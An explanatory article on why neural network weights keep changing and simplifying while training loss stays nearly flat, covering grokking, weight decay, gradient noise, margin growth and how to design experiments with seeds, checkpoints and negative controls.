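# How neural networks simplify internally while their training loss stays nearly flat

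## What it means for a network to simplify at nearly constant loss

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, the network's average error on a set of examples. The weights can keep changing while the loss curve is flat, even though a flat curve is usually taken to mean that learning has finished or stalled. Sometimes the network becomes simpler during this period, for example by relying on fewer weights or working in fewer internal dimensions, while its loss hardly changes.

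Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded a clear example in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on in-context regression. Each input is a list of pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise. The rule changes from list to list, and the network must predict each y from the pairs before it. Between training steps 126,000 and 320,000, the loss on data kept out of training fell by only 0.05, while the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the network's complexity, fell by 44.1. In contrast, between steps 1,000 and 40,000, when the network was learning the task, the loss fell by 2.21 and the complexity estimate rose by 149.

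The fall of 44.1 is well outside the noise in the estimate, which has a standard deviation of about 4 across random seeds. Many weights in the network's final normalization layer, which rescales the internal signals, also went to zero, and the network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in the estimate, though they don't think the mechanism is fully clear. The 0.05 change in loss is tiny next to 2.21 but less so next to 0.125, the level that noise in the y values alone keeps the loss above. "Nearly constant" therefore always needs a stated tolerance, and simplification means that a stated measure of complexity falls while the loss stays within that tolerance.

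### Loss, accuracy and weight decay

Training loss is the average error on the examples used to adjust the weights. Test loss is the average error on examples kept out of training. A network that does well only on the training examples has memorized them, while one that does well on both sets generalizes. Researchers track this over time by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen steps and measuring each one afterwards.

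Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. On classification tasks the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A network that gives every right answer a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives 90% has a loss of 0.11, but both are 100% accurate.

Most of the experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if reducing the training loss keeps pushing it back up. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect with a toy task. The network gets a string of thirty 1s and 0s and has to report whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are irrelevant. Trained on 1,200 fixed strings, the network first memorizes them, with large weights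 spread over all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrinks the weights on the irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumps when the last of those weights disappear. Training loss rises slightly just before the jump, because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even though this makes the fit slightly worse.

### Why the loss doesn't fix what is inside

The smallest possible two-layer network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If the task is to multiply by 6, the weights 2 and 3 solve it perfectly, and so do 1 and 6. The sum of squared weights is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second, and its minimum among perfect solutions is 12, when both weights equal √6. If the network moved from 1 and 6 to 2 and 3 while keeping the product of its weights at 6, its loss would stay at exactly zero, and it would become simpler as measured by the sum of squared weights.

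Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for two-layer linear networks of any size. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ doesn't change the output, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. But the hidden representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x, which can look completely different. When Braun and colleagues took a random walk through these equivalent settings, the weights and hidden representations changed while the output stayed the same. They also found a solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form an elephant. Requiring the smallest possible weights removes most of this freedom, and the similarities between hidden representations then depend only on the training data.

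Nonlinear networks have similar symmetries. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. In a network of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output either.

All of these changes preserve the network's output on every input. Other changes preserve it only on the training data, and these matter more for generalization. Because the data are finite, two weight settings can agree on every training example and disagree everywhere else. The zero-loss set, which consists of all weight settings that fit the training data equally well, contains both memorizing and generalizing networks.

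Networks can also reach the same error with different circuits, where a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. The standard example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks use a "Clock" method, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, while others use a qualitatively different method called "Pizza". It also found that changing a network's width or attention strength can switch it sharply from one method to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues, however, that both methods carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level detail.

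Such differences can persist through a lot of further training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks with different training histories through 10,000 more updates under common conditions. The two groups ended with average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%, but the paired networks still had measurably different internal representations and disagreed on 2.7% of predictions. The comparison matched the networks on accuracy, which is a weaker match than loss.

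### Modular addition and grokking

Much of the evidence on simplification comes from modular addition, mainly because researchers know what a correct general solution looks like and can check every possible input. The network is trained on part of a table of all sums a + b modulo some prime, and has to predict the rest. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol that carries no information about its digits or order, so the network can predict the missing entries correctly only by learning the structure of the operation.

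Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the prime 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. The transformer soon got every training pair right, and its training loss dropped quickly. Test accuracy stayed low and test loss high until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds.

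This pattern, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes to held-out data much later, is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named it in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy took almost a million steps to reach that level, with very little sign of generalization before step 100,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

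The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy passes a chosen threshold. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) used a threshold of 95% for 20 runs on a related task, composing permutations of five objects. Every run had fitted its training data by step 390. The median onset was step 64,050, but individual runs ranged from 27,600 to 160,500, so a single run doesn't reliably show how long the delay lasts.

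Grokking occurs only under some training conditions. Pearce and colleagues found that with too little weight decay their network never got past memorization, while with a larger amount the training and test losses fell together, without the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that early fit, long delay and late generalization occur even in a form of linear regression with weight decay, and that the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports a weaker effect on more natural data, including handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, using a slightly non-standard set-up. Modular addition exaggerates the gap between early fit and late generalization, which would be much harder to see in most practical runs.

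### Three kinds of flat loss

A flat loss curve can mean that the network hasn't learned the task yet, has only memorized the training data, or has already learned the task. A fall in complexity means something different in each case, and people often confuse the three.

In an early plateau, the loss stays high because the network hasn't yet learned the task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to output the sums of neighbouring numbers in a list. Each batch of data was new, so training and test loss were practically the same, and both stayed flat for a while before dropping. During the plateau, the network got the first output right, which only requires copying, and tended to repeat one symbol for the rest. Its hidden states, the internal vectors for each position, became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of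 about 0.95. The network's activations look very simple at this stage because they barely differ between positions. When the loss dropped, the hidden states spread out again. Gopalani and Hu saw the same collapse early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, so it isn't limited to toy tasks.

A memorization plateau is the stretch before grokking when training loss is flat and test loss is still high. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition run, both losses were flat from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 while the sum of squared weights fell.

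Test accuracy can rise before the training loss moves much. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) chose a window of training in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, and then trained 20 new networks on addition modulo 31. Within that window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. This is possible because cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as correctness, so a network that classifies every training pair correctly can have any loss between zero and log 31, about 3.4, which is the loss from uniform guessing. Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient gets, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. The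 experiment does not establish how common this behavior is under ordinary optimizers.

Runs with similar curves at this stage can differ internally. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes three events: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. It notes that the gaps between these events can have different causes.

In a late plateau, the network has learned the task and the test loss is flat and low. The regression transformer is one example. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) provide another in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*. They kept training a network on a simplified navigation task after it had reached high performance, to study how the responses of its units drift. Simplification during a late plateau can't cause generalization to ordinary test data, because the network already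 generalizes to it. Any benefit would have to appear elsewhere, such as on unusual inputs or in later training.

Distinguishing a memorization plateau from a late one requires both the training loss and the test loss. If the network sees each example only once, the two losses coincide, so telling an early plateau from a late one depends on the level of the loss and the accuracy on the task.

### Four places to look for simplicity

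Researchers measure simplicity in four places:

- The weights: their overall size, how many independent directions a weight matrix uses, or how short a description would reproduce them. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports a description-length measure that kept falling after the loss had levelled off.
- The circuits: how many inputs, components or frequencies the output really depends on.
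- The activations: how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, or how tightly examples of one class cluster together.
- The loss landscape: how the loss responds when the weights move. Flatness measures how little it rises. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold comes down, and a lower value means a simpler network.

These measures of simplicity often don't move together. Pearce and colleagues found networks that solved modular addition with a simple circuit, using only a few frequencies, but had large weight matrices for it. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) found that activations began to cluster by class before generalization appeared, and that networks can generalize without that clustering at all. Two measures of the same loss landscape can also disagree. In the regression transformer,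 the curvature of the loss began to rise at around step 120,000, which means the landscape was getting sharper. The local learning coefficient fell by 44.1 over the stretch of training that followed, which indicates that the network was getting simpler.

A flat loss curve therefore leaves two separate questions. The first is whether the network simplified. An answer has to name the measure, the checkpoints and the change in loss between them. It also needs a negative control, a comparison run in which the effect should be absent, such as a network that memorizes and never generalizes. The second question is whether the simplification predicts anything about what the network can do later. Simpler does not always mean better. While the regression transformer's complexity estimate fell, its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

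## Why weights keep changing when the loss barely does

Once a network fits its training data perfectly, the gradient of the training loss is zero and plain gradient descent stops. Weight decay or random noise in the gradient can still move the weights after that. Under cross-entropy, the gradient never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent alone keeps changing them. These causes move the weights in different directions, so the training setup largely determines which kind of simplification to look for.

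A network with two weights, a and b, can illustrate how each force works. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx, and the correct output is x. If x is always 1 or −1, the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero along the curve ab = 1, which contains both (4, 0.25) and (1, 1). The squared norm a² + b² is 16.06 at the first point and 2 at the second, which is its minimum on the curve.

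The same sum also measures sharpness. On the curve, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it, so its trace is also a² + b². A small nudge across the curve raises the loss about eight times as much at (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1). Moving from the first point to the second makes the weights smaller overall and the loss flatter, though in other networks one can happen without the other.

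Suppose first that only the loss acts on the weights. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a. The squares a² and b² change at the same rate, −2(ab − 1)ab, so a² − b² stays constant. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) traces this to a symmetry in which doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged. By the same argument, the squared size of the weights into each neuron of a ReLU network minus that of the weights out of it stays constant. The two-weight network moves along a hyperbola until it reaches the curve ab = 1, so its final weights depend on its initial ones.

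Finite steps break this law slightly. One gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)². That factor is 1 when the fit is perfect, so finite steps alone can't move the network along the curve either.

### Weight decay

Now add a penalty of (μ/2)(a² + b²), where μ sets the strength of the weight decay. The two squares change at slightly different rates:

- d(a²)/dt = −2(ab − 1)ab − 2μa²
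- d(b²)/dt = −2(ab − 1)ab − 2μb²

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the loss terms and leaves d(a² − b²)/dt = −2μ(a² − b²). The imbalance between the weights therefore decays as exp(−2μt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

The loss hardly registers this. The product ab changes at the rate −(ab − 1)(a² + b²) − 2μab. The first term pulls ab back toward 1 quickly, and the second pulls it down slowly. They balance where 1 − ab is about 2μ/(a² + b²), which makes the loss about 2μ²/(a² + b²)². With μ = 0.01 and a start at (4, 0.25), the run looks like this:

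| Time t | a | b | a² + b² | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.19 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.62 | 2.93 | 0.00002 |
| 200 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 0.00005 |
| Limit | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.98 | 0.00005 |

The squared norm falls eightfold while the loss stays below 0.0001. The loss rises slightly because the same pull toward zero displaces the weights further where the loss landscape is flatter. Pearce and colleagues saw a similar small rise in their toy task just before test accuracy jumped. But the sum of the loss and the penalty falls from 0.080 to 0.010, so plotting that sum would show a change that is hard to see in the loss curve.

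All this depends on μ being small. The network settles at ab = 1 − μ, so μ = 0.5 would leave a loss of 0.125, and any μ of 1 or more would drive both weights to zero.

### Norm minimization after memorization

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a general version of this slide. It starts with a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach roughly (0, 2) within about 10 steps, at which point the model would answer 3 + 5 with 10. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of weights that sum to 2 until they reach about (1, 1), where the model adds correctly.

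The theorem covers networks with squared-error loss and at least as many weights as there are training outputs to fit. It also assumes gradient flow, a network function that is smooth in the weights, a network that already fits its data, and a weight decay coefficient λ that tends to zero. The argument has three steps:

1. Gradient flow never increases the training loss plus λ times the squared norm. The training loss therefore can't exceed λ times the squared norm at the start, and a small enough λ keeps the network as close to the zero-loss set as desired.
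2. Near the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss points almost straight at it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set.
3. The loss therefore only holds the network near the set, and weight decay supplies all the motion along it.

Within the zero-loss set, the network moves in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest, which is a stronger result than the norm merely falling. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a similar result for a broader class of losses and gives the time scale. The network first follows the path it would take without weight decay, and the slow drift begins at a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Halving a small λ should therefore roughly double the time before the drift begins.

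Musat compared the actual weight updates with the predicted direction in five small networks that learned addition modulo 11. The two matched most closely while the networks were grokking. To rule out any effect of leftover loss, he then simulated only the first layer of a network learning addition modulo 37 and solved for the second layer exactly at every step, which kept the training loss at zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000, and the first-layer weights formed the circular patterns that grokked networks usually show. Generalization can therefore arrive late without any change in training loss, at least in this simplified simulation.

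Neither theorem guarantees that the drift improves generalization. Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem is purely about optimization. In Musat's toy model, the smallest weights that fit the example happen to perform addition. If the true rule had been "double the second number", the correct weights would have been (0, 2), and the same drift would have moved the network away from them.

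### When real runs leave this limit

Common optimizers can depart from the assumed gradient flow enough to reverse the result. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a tiny constant ε, and applies weight decay separately. Late in training, the gradients can become so small that ε dominates the denominator. AdamW then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of lr/ε, where lr is the nominal learning rate.

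Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found this in a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 97 under squared error. With a nominal learning rate of 0.001 and ε of 10⁻⁸, the effective learning rate was 100,000. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, long after the network had generalized, the norm of its first weight matrix grew from 726 to 1,040 despite weight decay. Only about half of the matrix's 128 directions grew, so its effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses, fell. When they restarted from the same checkpoints with a larger ε, which cut the effective learning rate to 1,000, the norm shrank to 658. Plain gradient descent with the same effective rate and the same shrinkage per step gave 662. Whether the weights grew or shrank thus depended on the balance between weight decay and a tiny leftover gradient, and that balance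 was controlled by ε, a setting few people look at.

Weight decay also wasn't necessary for grokking in this network, which reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,700 without it and about step 13,400 with a coefficient of 0.1. This looks like a counterexample to the claim by Boursier and colleagues that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. It may be a mild one, because training accuracy was still only 97.8% at step 8,000, so ordinary descent on the loss probably caused much of the improvement in test accuracy.

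*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that if gradients stay bounded, each step of SGD, AdamW, Muon or Lion multiplies the squared norm of the weights by at most 1 − λ and then adds at most a fixed amount ρ. The squared norm can still grow until it reaches ρ/λ, so this result doesn't show that the weights shrink in any particular run. It is therefore worth plotting the norm even when weight decay is on.

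### Growing margins under cross-entropy

Musat's theorem does not cover cross-entropy. Because this loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can always reduce it further by widening its margins. An example's margin is the gap between the output for the correct class and the largest other output. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so without weight decay the weights grow forever.

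The two-weight network shows what this does to its structure. Let it classify x as positive or negative, with the loss log(1 + exp(−ab)), so that the margin is ab. Gradient flow still keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from (4, 0.25), the weights change as follows:

| Margin ab | Training loss | a² + b² | a/b | ab/(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 16.1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 21.2 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
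| 14 | 0.000001 | 32.2 | 1.72 | 0.43 |

Accuracy is 100% from the start. The margin takes several hundred times as long to grow from 7 to 14 as it does to grow from 1 to 7, and the loss falls by less than 0.001 during that longer stretch. The squared norm grows by half over the same stretch, so by that measure the network is getting more complex. But relative to their size, the two weights are becoming more equal. The last column shows this with the normalized margin (the margin divided by the squared norm), which rises toward its maximum of 0.5, where a = b.

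Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, summarize two proofs about this late stage. Both concern homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by some factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. Lyu and Li showed that the normalized margin converges to its value at a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum. Ji and Telgarsky showed that the direction of the weights also converges, even though their length doesn't. Classification networks can therefore simplify late in training without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues note that grokking happens this way too, but tends to come much later and less sharply than with weight decay.

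Margins also keep growing after a network has generalized. When Mehendale and Chopra trained their network with cross-entropy at a learning rate of 0.003, the median margin on test inputs was 3.8 just before grokking began, 5.9 just after and 9.4 at the end of training. Wider margins let the outputs move further before any prediction changes, so a network can stay accurate under more damage to its weights without having become simpler. A complexity measure that relies on accuracy can therefore show a drop in complexity when only the margins have grown.

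Weight decay limits this growth. In the two-weight classifier, the push to widen the margin balances the decay when the probability of the wrong answer equals μ. With μ = 0.01, the margin stops growing at 4.6 and the loss stops falling at 0.01, so even a converged classifier has a loss slightly above zero.

### Noise in the gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each estimate differs a little from the true gradient. Researchers often study a simpler source of randomness called label noise, which adds a new random error to the target at every step.

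Under squared error with no weight decay, the imbalance a² − b² still shrinks if the error in the target is +σ or −σ with equal chance. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 minus η² times the squared residual. Even when ab = 1, the residual is about ±σ, so the factor is about 1 − η²σ². The imbalance therefore shrinks whatever the sign of the error, falling by a factor of e about every 1/(η²σ²) steps. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves this for any loss with the same rescaling symmetry, in an approximation that holds at small learning rates. Weight decay adds its own rate to the rate from the noise.

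In a general network, noise causes the drift indirectly. Random errors knock the weights off the zero-loss set, which is the floor of a valley in the loss, and the loss gradient pulls them back. These movements would cancel if the valley had the same shape everywhere. Where its walls get less steep in one direction along the floor, the pull back also moves the weights slightly in that direction, and these small movements add up over many steps.

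*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows where the drift stops. With label noise and squared error, a perfect fit attracts the network only if, among zero-loss solutions, it locally minimizes the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For the output abx, that quantity is a² + b². In general, it equals the Hessian trace on the zero-loss set, up to a constant factor.

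*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) shows that SGD with label noise behaves as if it were minimizing L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B and B is the batch size. When the learning rate is small, R is about a quarter of the Hessian trace. At higher learning rates, R penalizes the largest eigenvalues disproportionately. For the two-weight network, the penalty is (ησ²/(4B))(a² + b²), which is the same as weight decay with μ = ησ²/(2B).

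Damian and colleagues also find that momentum of 0.9 makes λ ten times larger, but *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) cites a proof that momentum leaves SGD's drift unchanged. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies each gradient's total effect on the weights by about ten, so the two results are compatible if the proof compares SGD with and without momentum at the same effective step size.

The drift is slow. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analyze it over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. Blanc and colleagues' analysis held only up to about η^(−1.6) steps. Li, Wang and Arora assume that η tends to zero, that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank, and that gradient flow from nearby points leads back to this surface. Under these assumptions, a network trained with label noise moves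 along the surface in the direction that lowers the Hessian trace fastest.

Lowering the learning rate slows the drift from label noise more than the drift from weight decay. With σ = 1, a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance in the two-weight network falls by a factor of e in 10,000 steps from label noise alone, and in 5,000 steps from weight decay alone with μ = 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.001, label noise needs a million steps and weight decay needs 50,000. A run that lowers its learning rate toward the end may therefore almost stop the drift from noise while weight decay continues to reduce the imbalance.

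With noise, the loss falls slowly, whereas under weight decay it rises slowly. The jitter adds about (ησ²/4B)(a² + b²) to the average loss, measured against the clean targets. In the run with η = 0.01, this contribution falls from about 0.04 to 0.005 as the landscape flattens.

Experiments support the basic prediction. Blanc and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to fit a curve through a few points. Without label noise, the fitted curve kept a length of about 5.2. With label noise, the network first reached nearly zero training error and then, much later, settled on a curve with a length of about 4.3. Damian and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, without weight decay, starting from two solutions that fitted all the training data but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. With label noise, the Hessian trace fell, and test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD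 from the first solution and to within 1% of it from the second. Li and colleagues proved that label noise helps a linear model find the few inputs that matter among d candidates. With label noise, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d, while gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d.

It would be wrong to conclude that any noise makes a network simpler. There are several exceptions:

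- Ordinary minibatch noise disappears at a perfect fit, because every example then has zero gradient. SGD without label noise or weight decay stays wherever it first reaches zero loss.
- If only one layer is trainable and the output is linear in its weights, the Hessian is the same everywhere on the zero-loss set. In Musat's addition model, label noise would have no reason to prefer (1, 1) to (0, 2), although weight decay does.
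- The structure of the noise matters. Ziyin and colleagues show that adding equal random noise to both weights makes a² − b² wander off instead of shrinking. Damian and colleagues also construct a case in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.
- Adam drifts toward lower sharpness too, but *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* finds that it reduces a different measure of sharpness from SGD.

The first exception doesn't apply to language models. Several words can often fill the same gap in a sentence, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities has a positive loss, and individual examples still produce gradients. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that at this optimum the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, a structure otherwise created by adding noise to the labels. SGD on fresh data therefore drifts toward a lower Hessian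 trace without added label noise, at a rate inversely proportional to the batch size. In the paper's experiments on artificial text, the trace kept falling after the validation loss had converged, and accuracy on other tasks rose as it fell. But the experiments used AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover and which usually applies weight decay too, so they can't show that noise was responsible.

### Before the loss first drops

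Weights also move during the early plateau, before the network has learned anything useful. The gradient is nonzero there, but when all the weights are tiny, large relative changes in them barely affect the output.

Here the two-weight network starts at a = 0.01 and b = 0, with squared error and no weight decay. While ab is close to zero, the equations reduce to da/dt = b and db/dt = a, so the sum a + b grows as exp(t) and the difference a − b shrinks as exp(−t). By t = 3, both weights are about 0.10 and differ by less than 1%, but the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49. It drops soon afterwards, once ab is no longer negligible.

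In a network with many neurons, the same process aligns their incoming weights. Chen and colleagues study a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, a tanh-like activation, and initial weights of typical size m^(−α), with α above ½. Each neuron has a vector of incoming weights and one outgoing weight. At first the network behaves almost like a linear one. The part of each incoming vector that points along the correlation between input and target grows exponentially, together with the outgoing weight, while the other parts hardly change. The incoming vectors, which started out pointing in all directions, therefore end up pointing along a few shared ones. The sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights also come to follow the same distribution, much as a and b became equal.

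The length of this plateau follows from the growth rate. Each neuron contributes a product of two weights, which starts at about m^(−2α) and grows as exp(2t). The sum over m neurons reaches order 1 when t is about ((2α − 1)/2) log m, which matches when Chen and colleagues prove the first drop ends. For α = 1, making the network ten times wider adds only about 1.15 units of time.

A network with large initial weights can instead fit its training data quickly while its weights stay close to where they started, but it often generalizes poorly. Boursier and colleagues identify this as a typical start for grokking, after which weight decay slowly changes the weights. The scale of the initial weights helps determine whether the flat stretch comes before or after the network fits the data.

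Aligned neurons make a network simple by any measure of how many directions its weights use, but they also limit what it can do. Chen and colleagues find that after its first drop, the loss enters a second plateau, which becomes much longer than the first as the network gets wider. Their experiments and a heuristic argument suggest that the network leaves this plateau only when the weights begin to separate again. The number of directions can therefore fall just before learning starts and may have to rise again before the network can learn more.

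## Planning the run and checking that the loss is flat

Weight decay and gradient noise act slowly, and an unsaved checkpoint can't be recovered, so it's best to choose the run length, number of seeds, checkpoints and control runs before training starts. After training, the next step is to check that the loss was flat, first on average and then for separate groups of examples, before computing any complexity measure.

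### How long to train

Weight decay sets a rough minimum for the length of the run. With AdamW and no gradients, the weights would shrink by a factor of e in 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small language model with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.05, which makes this time 20,000 steps, and their run lasted 50,000. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, it would be a million steps. Weight decay would then shrink the weights by only 1% in a run of 10,000 steps, which is too short to show whether it would eventually simplify the network.

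Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic for 200,000 steps. The effective rank of the embedding matrix, which holds one vector of weights for each number, kept falling long after the grokking onset. It came close to its final value a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the onset, which was about as long as the networks had taken to reach the onset. The delay ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the onset step, depending on the threshold used for "close".

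A similar network that groks at step 20,000 should therefore train to at least step 50,000, and well beyond that to show that the measure has levelled off. This ratio may not hold for other tasks. If the measure is still falling at the last step, the run shows only that the change finishes after that step.

### How many seeds

A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, but some runs were outliers.

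Small algorithmic tasks can vary much more between seeds. Truong trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with its weight norm held at one of seven levels, using three seeds for each. Only 16 of the 21 runs reached 90% test accuracy, and the onset could range from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 steps at the same level. If every run had the same 76% chance of success, there would be a 44% chance of seeing no failures with three seeds, compared with 7% with ten. Five seeds are a reasonable start when the curves agree, but a claim about timing needs ten or more.

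### Which checkpoints to save

Early changes can take tens of steps and late ones tens of thousands, so checkpoints should be logarithmically spaced early in training and evenly spaced later. For their 500,000-step regression run, Hoogland and colleagues combined 100 linearly spaced checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps, with 90 logarithmically spaced ones. If the logarithmic series starts at step 1, each of its checkpoints comes about 16% later than the one before, and about half fall in the first 1,000 steps, where the linear series has none. But the logarithmic series alone would leave gaps of around 40,000 steps near step 300,000, which are too wide to show when a change happened.

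Checkpoints can date a change only to within the interval between them. When storage is limited, researchers can log quantities that take little space, such as the weight norm, every few steps and save the full weights less often. If the log shows signs of a sudden change, they can restart from the last checkpoint before it and save more frequently. To reproduce the original run, the restart needs the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data as well as the weights. Truong leaves open how many checkpoints are enough to date a change after grokking.

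### Negative controls

Each control should use the same architecture as the main run. The two trained controls should also keep the same optimizer, weight decay and number of steps.

| Control | Set-up | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Shuffle the answers among the training examples, so that there is no rule to learn | The measure fell because the network found the rule, when fitting arbitrary answers lowers it too |
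| Memorization without generalization | Keep the true answers but use too few examples for the network to generalize | The fall is a sign of generalization, when any long run that fits its data shows it |
| Untrained network | Apply the measure to random initial weights | Training created the structure, when the architecture or the measuring method produces it |

Random labels usually take longer to fit, so it helps to compare the runs at matched training loss as well as at the same step. This control also needs a fixed training set, repeated many times, because a language model trained on each text only once can't memorize shuffled answers.

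Very weak weight decay can also keep a network from generalizing, but it changes the weight norm directly, so cutting the number of training examples gives a cleaner control. The memorizing run has to last as long as the main run, because it might still grok late, and its test accuracy should stay near chance. In one of Truong's settings, test accuracy levelled off near 99% and the embedding's effective rank stayed high. Those networks are a useful comparison, but they had generalized almost completely, so they can't serve as memorization controls.

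*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows why it matters to include an untrained network for comparison. The experiments applied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into separate features, to Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Automatic scores for how well the features can be explained were similar for trained and randomized transformers, while a control designed to score at chance level did score at that level. A high score therefore doesn't show that training created the features. For measures that depend on the size of the weights, adding a second untrained network, rescaled to the trained network's norm, helps.

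### A number for flatness

Choose a window of training, preferably before looking at any complexity measure, and evaluate every checkpoint on the same examples. Then compute three numbers, separately for the training loss and the test loss:

- **Change:** the difference in loss between the start and end of the window, averaged over seeds. Note the highest and lowest values too, in case the loss moves and comes back.
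- **Seed variation:** the average gap between the losses of two seeds at the same step, taken over all pairs of seeds and all steps in the window.
- **Preceding drop:** how far the loss fell in the last stretch of training when it was clearly falling.

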